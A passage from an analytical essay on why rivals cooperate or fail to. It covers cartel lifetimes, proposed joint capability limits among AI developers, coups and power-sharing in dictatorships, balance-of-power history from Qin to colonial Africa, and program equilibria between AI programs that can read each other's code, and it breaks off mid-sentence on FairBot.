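Threats may still be useful despite this evidence. In the simplest repeated games, players never have to carry out a threat that works, so retaliation means that deterrence has failed. Almost every cartel in the sample could threaten to retaliate, so comparing those that retaliated with those that did not provides little evidence of how cartels would fare without any threat.

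Before the First World War, the American bromine producer Dow Chemical had agreed to stay out of markets reserved for German producers. The war stopped the Germans from exporting, so they could no longer punish Dow, and Dow began selling in their markets. This is only one case, and the war changed much else, but it suggests that the threat of punishment had helped keep Dow to the agreement.

The evidence fits less well with models in which firms sustain a cartel through occasional price wars because they cannot tell cheating from weak demand. Most of the 81 cartels tried to tell the two apart by exchanging sales figures or other information. Members of an American sugar cartel usually ignored small violations or matched them, without returning to full competition. Successful firms seem to put more effort into making cheating visible and unprofitable than into punishing it.

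### The cartels nobody discovers

Most modern evidence comes from cartels that the authorities caught, and these may not be typical. Their average lifetime may overstate how long cartels last, because cartels that collapse within months may disappear before anyone notices. It may also understate how long they last, because cartels that are easy to detect are likely both to enter the data and to be short-lived.

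Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, worked out when each effect is stronger. If every cartel faces the same yearly risks of collapse and discovery, discovered and undiscovered cartels have the same average lifetime. Discovery shortens cartels' lives, but the discovered cartels are still a representative sample. The sample is biased only when the risks differ between cartels.

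Suppose every cartel has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, while the yearly chance of collapse is 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half. In one model, the average cartel then lasts 3.5 years, but the average discovered cartel lasts 4.4. If the chance of collapse is instead 10% for all cartels, and the chance of discovery is 10% for half and 50% for the other half, the average cartel still lasts 3.5 years, but the average discovered cartel lasts only 3.1.

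Harrington and Wei then applied the model to 224 American cartels that began between 1960 and 1985, which lasted 5.8 years on average. They estimated that this figure could be as much as 15% too low or 10% too high, so the average for all cartels would be between about 5.3 and 6.8 years. They put the yearly chance that a cartel ends, through collapse or discovery, at 17%.

This makes it less likely that the familiar five-year figure is badly wrong, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how the risks vary among cartels that nobody has observed, and on the recorded dates being correct. Authorities can usually date a cartel's end more accurately than its beginning, and they count only the years they can document, so real lifetimes may be longer. The data exclude firms that tried to form a cartel and never reached a deal.

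How long a cartel lasts also depends heavily on the law. Harrington and Wei mention an estimate that legal manufacturing cartels in Finland between 1951 and 1990 had a 4% chance of ending in any given year. At a constant rate, that implies an average life of 25 years. The comparison is rough because the countries and methods differ, but it suggests that illegal cartels may be a poor guide to how long powerful agents can cooperate when nobody is trying to stop them.

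### Whether a break-up helps customers

A cartel can do harm in a few years. The graphite electrode cartel lasted from 1992 to 1997, about as long as the average cartel, and American prices rose by more than 50% during that time. In Canada, where two firms had over 90% of the market, prices rose by more than 90%. Some of the increase may have had other causes, such as the cost of raw materials.

When a cartel fails, its members sometimes merge rather than compete. Firms in the Canadian oil industry did this when they could not keep a price agreement. Firms that merge no longer have to rely on each other's promises, much as Octavian no longer had to share power after he defeated Antony.

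Outsiders can also encourage betrayal. Since 1993, the first cartel member to confess to the American government has automatically avoided criminal penalties, provided that it comes forward before an investigation begins. Each member now has to worry that another will confess first. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year to about two a month.

Offers of leniency to members who confess may work best against cartels that are already weak. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc reported a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, after a large rival had refused to join and the cartel had lost most of its effect on prices. The company did not report its cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. Levenstein and Suslow count a cartel's end through confession as a natural death because, although the law makes betrayal more attractive, the member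 still weighs it against the profit from staying.

### AI developers and a joint limit

Leading AI developers have begun to discuss agreements to limit how capable their systems become. The stated aim is to protect the public, but the developers face many of the same obstacles as a cartel.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits that developers could take their systems past only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, and said that it had lost ground itself by pausing training and testing of its most capable models, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The developers would therefore face much the same problem as the two generals who promised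 to disband their troops. The proposal also did not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check, so the rivals would still have to bargain over the terms.

They would also need a way to tell whether everyone was complying. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) replied for the rival developer Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains models on tasks such as writing code, so a developer could respect the limit and still build a much more capable system. The sugar refiners likewise kept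 finding new ways to cheat that the existing rules did not cover.

When firms report measurements of their progress, they also reveal that progress to their rivals. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. European cardboard makers reduced this problem by sending their sales figures to a Swiss company, which returned only combined totals. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and check its safety practices, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Outside inspectors could in principle verify that developers were keeping to a limit without showing each one everything about its rivals, though the inspectors would need access to every developer.

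Competition law may be another obstacle. American and European law forbids almost all agreements between rival firms to fix prices or divide markets. An agreement to limit capability is different, but developers who are unsure how a court would treat it have a reason to avoid the detailed talks needed to make it work. Cartels face a similar trade-off when they use a trade association. In the 2011 study, using one made natural death much less likely but raised the yearly risk of prosecution about two and a half times, probably because it left more evidence.

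## How ruling groups hold together or split

People who rule a country together have no court above them to enforce their promises to each other. Those who betray the group may risk their lives, while firms that betray a cartel risk losing profits. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik describes a dictator's two basic problems as controlling the population and sharing power with the generals, party officials or relatives who keep him in office. The people who force dictators out usually come from inside the regime, so Svolik thinks researchers have concentrated too much on the first problem.

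### Who removes dictators

Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through an established procedure, such as an election, a vote of the ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could establish what happened in 303 of these cases.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
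| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any forced removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out. The term covers both the officers' overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966 and Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

The 68% is the share of coups among only those exits from power that broke the rules, 205 of 303. In their 2026 survey, Egorov and Sonin quote these numbers as if the 303 were rulers of every kind. Gehlbach and colleagues report that about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the period broke the rules, so insiders forced out roughly 45% of all leaders who left, which is still far more than popular uprisings did.

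Other counts differ considerably. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, cites a dataset with only about 145 irregular exits from 1945 to 2015, but coups make up more than half of those too. All these figures show who removed the leader, not why. Insiders sometimes act because of mass protests, in which case popular anger is part of the cause.

### How a ruler outgrows his allies

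Most dictators begin with allies strong enough to remove them. In Svolik's account, only the threat of a coup effectively deters a dictator from taking power at his allies' expense. But a coup may fail, and the allies can't fully see what he is doing.

A made-up example shows how these two difficulties combine. Suppose the allies' positions are worth 60 to them while the ruler keeps their deal. If he is secretly gathering power, perhaps by putting his own men in charge of the palace guard, and nobody stops him, that value will fall to 20. A coup has a 0.7 chance of success, in which case a new leader restores the deal. If it fails, the allies get nothing, so a coup is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42.

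Rebelling is worth 42 to the allies, while staying loyal is worth 20 if the ruler is cheating and 60 if he isn't. If they think he is cheating with probability *s*, staying loyal is worth 60 − 40*s*, so they rebel only when *s* is above 0.45. Now suppose that each step he gets away with lowers a coup's chance of success by 0.2. The allies can see that the balance of power has changed, but they don't know whether he is taking another step.

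| Steps completed | Chance that a coup succeeds | Value of a coup | How sure the allies must be before they rebel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 42 | More than 45% |
| One | 0.5 | 30 | More than 75% |
| Two | 0.3 | 18 | They never rebel |

After the ruler has taken two steps to increase his power, his allies would put up with a third even if they saw it coming. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat, and one who still has to fear his allies a contested autocrat. Stalin started as the first among equals and became an established autocrat.

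Svolik expects such takeovers to be rare but to happen in every kind of dictatorship. In the example, a ruler with an even chance of surviving each of the two steps would survive both only a quarter of the time.

Established autocrats tend to stay in power for a long time and to lose it for reasons unrelated to their allies. A foreign invasion ended Saddam Hussein's rule, a popular uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's, and Stalin died of a stroke. These cases fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because it is hard to know that a ruler's allies could not have removed him except by observing that they never did.

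### Why allies leave resistance to others

A ruler's allies may fail to stop him even when they can see what he is doing. Everyone in the ruling group is safer if somebody stops him, but whoever tries may be imprisoned or killed. A faction that is the only one strong enough to act can't rely on anyone else to do it, but when several are strong enough, each can hope that another will take the risk. A large group of powerful insiders may therefore restrain a ruler less than a small group would.

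Suppose any one of several factions could stop the ruler alone, and doing so would harm it half as much as letting him succeed. If there were only one faction, it would act. When there are more and each must guess what the others will do, there is an equilibrium in which every faction acts with the same probability. In that equilibrium, the chance that nobody acts is 25% with two factions and 42% with five.

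Coup attempts in autocracies since 1946 fit this argument. A 2026 statistical analysis of 2,515 years of autocratic rule counts attempts by insiders to replace the leader while keeping the regime. Officers made fewer attempts where the ruling party was strong, and party officials made fewer where the army was strong. Armoured vehicles are slow to deploy in cities and make a military coup harder. A one-standard-deviation increase in an army's reliance on them was associated with a 12% rise in the likelihood of a coup attempt by party officials, as one would expect if they could no longer leave it to the army to remove the leader.

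Distrust could produce much the same pattern. An insider who moves against the ruler has to worry that another strong faction will take the ruler's side. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that conflicting interests can leave apparently powerful insiders unable to agree on when or how to challenge a dictator. The result for mechanised armies is harder to explain by distrust, because armoured vehicles hinder an army in staging a coup but not in protecting a ruler from one. Party officials would still have to fear that the army would take his side. But insiders may simply have been content in some of the quiet years.

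Vladimir Putin's Russia may be an example of either problem. At first he faced rich businessmen, senior figures from the security services and officials from Boris Yeltsin's government, all with power of their own. He weakened them step by step, and they never combined to stop him.

### When rulers purge their allies

Secrecy explains less about purges, because other insiders usually know when a ruler dismisses or arrests a rival. An open purge is dangerous for the ruler because it gives his targets a reason to strike while they still command troops. The declining side in Fearon's and Powell's models of war has a similar reason to attack early.

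A ruler therefore has most reason to purge when his rivals are temporarily unable to retaliate. This may be true in the weeks after a successful coup, when the new ruler's supporters hold the capital and his rivals have had little time to organise. In the example above, allies whose coup would have only a 0.3 chance of success put up with an open purge. If that chance will soon return to 0.7, the ruler does better to purge at once than to wait. This puts the people who helped him into office at risk, because they have just shown that they know how to overthrow a government.

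Choosing whom to purge is also difficult. The strongest rival is the most dangerous to leave in place, but he is the most capable of fighting back. In one formal model of this choice, both powerful and fairly weak dictators start conflicts with their inner circle. Insiders who band together for protection can lead the dictator to purge more of them. This is a problem for any group that hopes to restrain a strong member by uniting against it.

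This mistrust does the ruling group a lot of harm even when no coup takes place. Egorov and Sonin point out that competent subordinates are more dangerous to a dictator than incompetent ones, so he has reason to appoint loyal people who are bad at their jobs. He may end up poorly informed about his own country. China's emperors faced a similar choice. An elite that could act together would have made the state stronger but could also have revolted. Many emperors deliberately kept the elite divided.

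### What makes shared power last

Rulers often try to keep allies loyal with money, houses and well-paid posts. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that this does not count as sharing power unless it also shifts power, so that the ruler would be worse off if he broke his promise. In Saudi Arabia, for example, citizens get lucrative public jobs in return for staying out of political organisations, but the arrangement gives them no way to make the government keep paying.

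One way to shift power is to give an ally command of troops. Suppose a ruler promises a general 40 of the 100 in spoils he collects each year. A coup would cost the general 10 and, if it succeeded, bring him all 100. If his chance of success is 0.2, a coup is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to him, so the ruler can cut the general's share to 10 without provoking one. Putting the general in charge of the capital's garrison might raise his chance to 0.5. A coup would then be worth 40, and the ruler would have to keep his promise. If the garrison raised the chance to 0.7, a coup would be worth 60, and the general would no longer settle for 40.

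Meng and colleagues call an ally's weapons a double-edged sword, because they protect his share but also let him attack. The Kurds in northern Iraq had their own militia, which made it risky for Baghdad to break deals that gave them autonomy. When wars with the United States weakened the central government, the Kurds' existing army and administration helped the region become independent in practice.

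A ruler will therefore share power only in fairly narrow circumstances. His rival must be able to punish him for refusing and willing to leave him alone if he agrees, and the ruler must prefer a smaller share of power to the risk of a fight.

Institutions can also help make rulers' promises believable, with less risk of violence. After 1688 the English Parliament approved the Crown's budget for only one year at a time, so the king had to keep returning to it for money. But a promise to respect a parliament or a term limit means little if the ruler can easily abolish it. Meng and colleagues call this a Catch-22, in which rulers with weak institutions can't use them to make believable promises. Many ruling parties have the same weakness and do not outlive their founders. Parties that existed before they took power usually constrain a leader more than parties a president creates for himself.

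*The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (Boix and Svolik, 2013) explains why a dictator might accept such limits. Secrecy makes his allies suspicious, and they may rebel even if he has done nothing wrong. A council that meets on fixed dates under known rules lets them check on him, because everyone can see if he stops calling meetings or fills seats without a vote. This makes a mistaken coup against an honest ruler less likely and a dishonest ruler more likely to get caught. A council or court also gives his supporters somewhere to talk, so that they can treat an attack on one of them as an attack on all.

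Boix and Svolik add that institutions of this kind work only if the allies could carry out a credible rebellion. The table above shows why. Better information helps in the first two rows, where the allies would rebel if they were sure enough. In the last row, they already have all the information they need and still don't rebel.

### Regular succession in Mexico and China

For much of the twentieth century, the Institutional Revolutionary Party governed Mexico without violent struggles over succession. Each president served a single six-year term and chose his successor. An ambitious politician who missed out could expect another vacancy in six years, and might do better to wait than to plot. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008) argues more generally that a dictator's promises become believable when a party controls access to office.

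Naming a successor early can endanger a ruler, because the successor gains followers and may be tempted not to wait. Mexico's fixed terms probably reduced this danger, since the successor knew when his turn would come. The arrangement did not protect the party's other leaders forever, as presidents gradually learned to break up alliances among them and sidelined the party itself.

In China, Mao listened to other leaders until about 1958 and later overrode them. After Deng Xiaoping's reforms in the 1980s, the main bodies of the party and government began to meet regularly under formal rules. In 2012, Svolik treated Chinese politics since Jiang Zemin as a leading example of institutions that let members of a ruling group monitor one another.

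The example now looks weaker because China has since removed the restrictions on its paramount leader's power, as Egorov and Sonin note. The rules had helped leaders share power for some decades, but they did not stop a later leader from escaping them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether his colleagues were too weak to resist, each hoped someone else would, or most of them approved.

### When the leader falls and the regime survives

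A coup may change very little for the population. In 1970 Hafez al-Asad's faction of Syria's Baath Party took power from other members of the party, which led to two generations of rule by his family. Asad ruled until his death in 2000, and before he died he assembled a coalition of old comrades, business leaders and party officials that would accept his son Bashar as president.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) built a dataset that records the end of a regime separately from the fall of its leader. They found that treating every change of leader as a change of regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50%. Counting only transitions to democracy as regime changes overstates their survival by 100%, because many autocracies give way to another autocracy.

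These two errors allow a rough estimate of how often the ruled gain. If autocratic regimes last 12 years on average, and both percentages are errors in that average, leaders would change about every 6 years and transitions to democracy would come about every 24. Over 24 years, there would be four changes of leader, two changes of regime and one transition to democracy. About half of the regimes that fall would therefore give way to democracy, but only about a quarter of leadership changes would bring it. The share for coups alone could be higher or lower, because these changes of leader include natural deaths and orderly successions.

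Division among insiders can also hurt the population by freeing the ruler from restraint. Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, as he was ceasing to listen to his colleagues, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. If his colleagues had acted together, they might have stopped the campaign sooner, even if they had no intention of giving up the party's power.

Some rulers try to avoid coups by keeping whole ethnic groups out of government. An excluded group can no longer plot from inside the state, but it has more reason to raise an army of its own, which makes civil war more likely. The ruler may accept this risk because rebels without access to the state are less likely to remove him than conspirators within it.

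A split in a ruling group is more likely to help outsiders when they are already pressing for change. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest to condemn riots elsewhere in Romania, and the crowd turned on him. He ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd, but as protests spread across the country the army refused to keep using force, and he was under arrest within three days.

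## Whether rival states unite, balance or stay divided

Strong states that share a region have no government above them, and any of them may try to conquer the rest. According to balance-of-power theory, such attempts usually fail because the other states resist. States can resist by building up their own strength (internal balancing) or by forming alliances (external balancing) (McCallion, 2024, *Grand Strategy*). Kenneth Waltz, who published the best-known version of the theory in 1979, argued that a balance will return whenever states want to survive and have no common ruler.

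According to the theory, then, power stays divided because states coordinate successfully. Whenever one state grows too strong, the others act together or at least arm themselves. But stopping a conqueror is a joint good, like Olson's frontier fort, so a state that does not fight is just as safe afterwards as the states that did.

Suppose a rising state has a strength of 5, six others have 2 each, and the larger force always wins. Any three of the six can stop it together. Fighting lowers a state's payoff by 3, and losing its independence lowers it by 10. An outcome where exactly three states fight is stable, because each is needed and none gains by leaving. An outcome where nobody fights is also stable, because a state that resisted alone would lose 3 and still lose its independence.

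Delay makes resistance harder. If the rising state conquers one neighbour and can use that neighbour's army, its strength grows to 7, and stopping it takes four of the remaining five states. After a second conquest its strength is 9, and the four survivors have only 8 between them. But if conquests added nothing to its strength, even the last three states could stop it.

### A test outside Europe

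Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so European evidence cannot show that it holds elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines older and non-European state systems. The eight full studies cover seven systems, since two concern Rome. They appear in *The Balance of Power in World History*, edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007).

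| System | Period studied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated much of the region, then fell |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BC | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| India | About 600–232 BC | The Mauryan Empire took most of the subcontinent |
| China | 656–221 BC | Qin conquered all its rivals |
| Mediterranean | Rome's rise, especially around 200 BC | Rome dominated |
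| The Americas | 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas dominated their regions until Spain conquered them |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China was the leading power for most of the period |

Kaufman and colleagues counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. Helping the strongest state against a local enemy did not count, even if the helper was acting in self-defence. They checked both whether power stayed divided and whether states tried to keep it divided, since a conqueror might win despite serious resistance.

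They found no general tendency towards balance, and in most of the cases one state came to dominate. They suggest that resistance may fall short because states leave the fighting to others or join the stronger side for a share of the gains. When several states are ambitious, it may also be unclear which is the most dangerous, and defeating one can leave another free to dominate.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

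For about three centuries, ancient China seemed to fit the theory. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui describes a series of states that tried to dominate and failed. An alliance led by Qi checked Chu in 656 BC, and Jin checked Chu again in 632 BC. Between 354 and 340 BC, Qi intervened twice when Wei attacked its neighbours, and Wei suffered decisive defeats.

Qin, in the far west, was weaker than the other great powers until it began reorganising itself for war in 356 BC. It gave land to all registered men, taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence, introduced universal conscription and set up an administration that reached individual households. Before these reforms Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. From 356 to 221 BC it started 51 of 95, and its rivals formed alliances in response only eight times.

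The six states that Qin eventually conquered were often busy fighting each other. Hui counts 27 of the 95 wars as attacks among them. The political scientist Qi Haixia adds in *Balancing in Ancient China* that states often made up for land lost to Qin by taking land from another state. In 251 BC Yan attacked Zhao, which had recently fought two major campaigns against Qin.

Qin encouraged this mistrust. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 li of land (a li is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with the state of Qi. He did so but received only 6 li. He then attacked Qin in revenge and lost badly, and Qi did not help him. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

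Qin's rivals also recognised the danger late. For decades the state of Qi looked more threatening, and in 284 BC five states, including Qin, joined forces and crushed it. Hui thinks Qin became the unmistakable threat only then. Yet in 279 BC Zhao agreed to a peace that protected Qin's rear while it attacked Chu. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and by Hui's estimate the other six states combined could no longer match it. The alliance of 247 BC still won a campaign, but between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered the six one at a time.

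Qi Haixia argues that restraint helped Qin hide its ambitions. For most of its rise, Qin demanded pieces of territory rather than annexing a whole great power, which the other states would have seen as breaking a basic rule. Wei and the state of Qi did break that rule, and both provoked coalitions that defeated them. Qi Haixia counts four of the eight coalitions against Qin as successful, while Hui counts three, but none stopped Qin for good. The state of Qi stayed out of the last three.

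### How Rome's rivals lost separately

Some people in the eastern Mediterranean saw the danger from the west early. According to the Greek historian Polybius, an envoy named Agelaus urged the Greeks in 217 BC to stop fighting one another, warning that the winner of the war between Rome and Carthage would not stop at Italy. The Greeks made peace, but it did not last. Two years later, Philip V of Macedon allied with the Carthaginian general Hannibal. Rome kept Philip occupied by allying with his enemies in Greece, and he never landed an army in Italy.

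After Rome had beaten Carthage, Pergamon and Rhodes asked it to intervene in the east. Philip V of Macedon and Antiochus III, who ruled much of the Near East, were taking territory from Egypt, whose king was a child. The two smaller states feared these neighbours more than they feared Rome. Kaufman and colleagues point out that such a choice can be reasonable, because a strong state far away may seem less dangerous than a slightly weaker one nearby. In this case, it helped Rome defeat both Philip and Antiochus.

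While Philip fought Rome, Antiochus took more territory for himself instead of helping. A few years later Philip helped Rome against Antiochus. In 168 BC Rome destroyed the Macedonian monarchy while Antiochus IV was invading Egypt. A Roman envoy then told him to leave Egypt, and he obeyed.

The historian Arthur Eckstein argues in a 2006 book, as summarised by the blogger ahorbinski, that Rome dominated the Mediterranean by the 160s BC at the latest but was no more warlike than its rivals. If Rome was no more warlike, its rivals had little reason to single it out early. Rome decisively beat Philip and Antiochus separately, so nobody can know whether they would have won together.

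### Why Europe stayed divided

Realists, who explain international politics mainly through power and security, can reply that modern Europe was different. Every attempt to dominate the continent failed, from the Habsburgs to Hitler. Britain was rich, protected by the sea and willing to pay others to fight. Russia and later the United States joined the contest from outside its original centre. If today's states are more like those of modern Europe than those of ancient China, the European record may be the better guide.

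Hui thinks Europe's would-be conquerors were also unusually weak. The French and Habsburg rulers relied on mercenaries, expensive loans and the sale of public offices. Their armies mutinied when the money ran out, and even victorious rulers struggled to govern the territory they had taken. Conquests therefore added little to their strength, much as in the version of the example where the last three states can still stop the rising one.

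The French Revolution replaced many of these arrangements, and Napoleon then came much closer to dominating the continent. But half of the 600,000 troops he sent against Russia in 1812 came from allies, who could change sides. Qin had raised an army of the same size from its own population to invade Chu, although France may have had more people than all the Chinese states combined. Some scholars think Napoleon lost because he attacked too many countries, and that balancing contributed little to his defeat. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule a whole continent must eventually attack neutral states and allies too, so what matters is how and in what order they attack.

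Domination may also be hard to reverse. China did split again, for example in the third century AD, but later dynasties reunited it. An essay published by Oxford University Press (2019) therefore goes too far in stressing that China's system of separate states never reappeared. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), Daniel Nexon summed up a review of four books by concluding that the stronger forms of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence, although a weaker one might not be. States may often try to balance, even if this does not reliably keep power divided.

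These cases are enough to refute the claim that a balance always returns, but not to estimate how often it does. There are only a few, and the 95 wars of Qin's rise are not independent tests, because each victory made the next one easier. The result also depends on the dates chosen. If Hui's study of China had ended in 357 BC, it would have seemed to support the theory. Scholars also chose which cases to study, and they may know more about systems that produced an empire, since empires tend to leave more records than the small states they absorb.

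### How often allies keep their promises

An alliance can stop a conqueror only if its members fight. Early studies found that states joined their allies in war only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many treaties did not require this. Some required only neutrality or consultation, and others applied only to a particular enemy or region. They compared what allies did with what they had promised, and found that allies kept their commitments 74.5% of the time.

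In 2018 Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann used a similar method but moved the end of the period from 1944 to 2003. They found that states honoured only 50% of commitments overall and 41% of defence pacts. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) examined the methods behind these estimates. Its figures imply that allies honoured defence pacts in about 61% of tests before 1945 and only about 14% of those since.

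Part of the drop may come from how the researchers counted support. They counted an ally as taking part in a war only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. In 1958, when China shelled islands that Taiwan controlled, the United States sent warships and escorted supply convoys but did not join the fighting. This counts as a broken promise, although the treaty only required the United States to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes". In 1969 the United States had defence commitments to both El Salvador and Honduras when they went to war with each other, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

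The count also leaves out alliances that deter attacks. Suppose 80 out of 100 alliances are reliable, with a 5% chance each of being attacked, and the other 20 are unreliable, with a 50% chance each. On average, attackers will test 4 reliable alliances and 10 unreliable ones, so only 29% of the tested alliances will prove reliable, compared with 80% of all alliances. This problem is probably worse for the recent period, because war tested only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53% of those active earlier.

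A later count with updated data found that allies fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances tested by war over 200 years. It also found that alliances with many members were less reliable after 1945, but a few closely related cases explain much of the difference.

Strong states may be especially unreliable allies. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that major powers broke their treaties more often than other states between 1816 and 1944, and argued that they lose less by doing so. Violations were also more likely among non-democracies and when a state's power had changed. Research described by IGCC, a University of California institute, puts more weight on strategic circumstances and opportunities to back out than on whether a state is democratic.

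A coalition can be unreliable even when each of its members is fairly reliable. If a coalition needs three allies and each independently has a 74.5% chance of fighting, all three will fight only 41% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, all three will fight 12.5% of the time. Real allies watch each other, so one ally's firm commitment may encourage the others, and its hesitation may discourage them.

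### Rivals who share out the weak

Keeping a balance among strong states does not necessarily protect weak ones. In 1772 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and its gains alarmed Austria. Prussia, which wanted Polish land, promoted a settlement in which the three states each annexed part of Poland. They avoided a wider war, and Poland lost nearly a third of its territory.

Poland then tried to use their rivalry by making a defensive alliance with Prussia in 1790. When Russia invaded two years later, Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in a second partition. In 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria took what was left. The three powers distrusted one another throughout, but they needed little trust because they could take land in stages and each could see what the others received.

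At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments agreed on rules for trade along the Congo and Niger rivers and for new claims on the African coast. No African government took part. European governments settled most of the continent's borders in later agreements, often between just two of them, rather than at the conference itself. Competition sped up the conquest, because each government had a reason to claim land before another did. By 1914 Europeans controlled about nine tenths of Africa, and only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent.

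### When rivalry helps the weak

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claim to the Lao lands east of the Mekong. Britain did not fight to prevent this. But as rivals, Britain and France both preferred a buffer between their empires, and in 1896 each promised not to send troops into Siam's central river basin without the other's consent. Siam lost more territory to both over the next thirteen years but stayed independent. The agreement helped, as did reforms the Siamese government had carried out, which made it harder for outsiders to justify taking over.

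Ethiopia relied more on its own strength. Emperor Menelik II bought modern weapons from several European suppliers, including Italy, which wanted to control his country. When Italy invaded, his army of perhaps 100,000 defeated a much smaller Italian force at Adwa in 1896. European rivalry later worked against Ethiopia. Britain and France wanted Italy's support against Germany, so they did little to stop Mussolini, whose forces took the capital in 1936.

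Siam and Ethiopia are well known partly because they survived, so they can't show how often this strategy works. Samori Touré, who ruled a large state in West Africa, sought British protection against France. Britain refused, and French troops captured him in 1898.

Colonisers often conquered people even while openly at war with each other, and this history has since been used in arguments about AI. Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro were partners in the Spanish conquest of Peru, but their supporters went to war with each other in 1537. Pizarro's side executed Almagro, and Almagro's supporters later murdered Pizarro. The Inca ruler Manco had already rebelled and besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco, but he could not drive them out. He and his successors kept a small independent state in the mountains until 1572, while Spain held most of Peru.

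In North America, Native nations gained more from rivalry because Britain and France both needed their trade and military help. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, negotiated with both empires for decades and could threaten to move closer to either. This bargaining power shrank when France gave up Canada in 1763. Around the Great Lakes, British commanders had already cut back the customary gifts to their Native allies, and many nations there went to war with Britain that year. They had taken no part in the treaty that transferred France's claims to their land to Britain.

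## Whether AI systems could make promises that people cannot

Rival generals, firms and states often fail to coordinate because they cannot prove what they know or intend, and because nobody can hold them to a promise. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to overcome both problems. An AI system is a computer file, so another system could in principle read, copy and run it to find out what it will do.

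### Programs that read each other

Suppose the two generals who promised to disband their troops each have to put a computer program in charge of their army. Each program receives the text of the other before it acts. General A submits a program that disbands the troops if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise keeps them.

1. If B submits the same program, the texts match, both armies disband and each general gets 2.
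2. If B submits any other program, A's program finds a difference and keeps its troops, so B gets at most 1.
3. B therefore does best to submit the same program, and the same reasoning applies to A.

Cooperation is now stable even though the generals play only once and no court or later punishment enforces the deal. Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of outcome a program equilibrium in 2004, but *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the copy-only program back to a 1984 paper.

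Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses as a benchmark. Programs can sustain any average result that the players could reach by acting independently, even an unfair one, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it to. Suppose A's program disbands with probability two thirds and B's always disbands, provided that each finds the program it expects. A then gets 2.33 on average and B gets 1.33, the same as when A openly cheated every third year. That earlier arrangement needed a δ of about 0.83, but this one works regardless of how patient the players are.

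*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that two programs that always keep their troops are also in equilibrium. So although readable programs can solve the problem of keeping a deal, the generals still have to choose which deal to make.

### Programs that prove or simulate

The copy-only program is fragile. If two developers wrote versions that differed by even a single space, both programs would keep their troops.

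Bárász and colleagues studied a sturdier program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will disband its troops when facing FairBot, and disbands its own only if it finds one. An opponent that keeps its troops can't exploit FairBot, because there is no valid proof that the opponent will disband.

Two copies of FairBot might seem stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. A result in logic from 1955, Löb's theorem, shows that they are not. It says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies it to FairBot roughly as follows:

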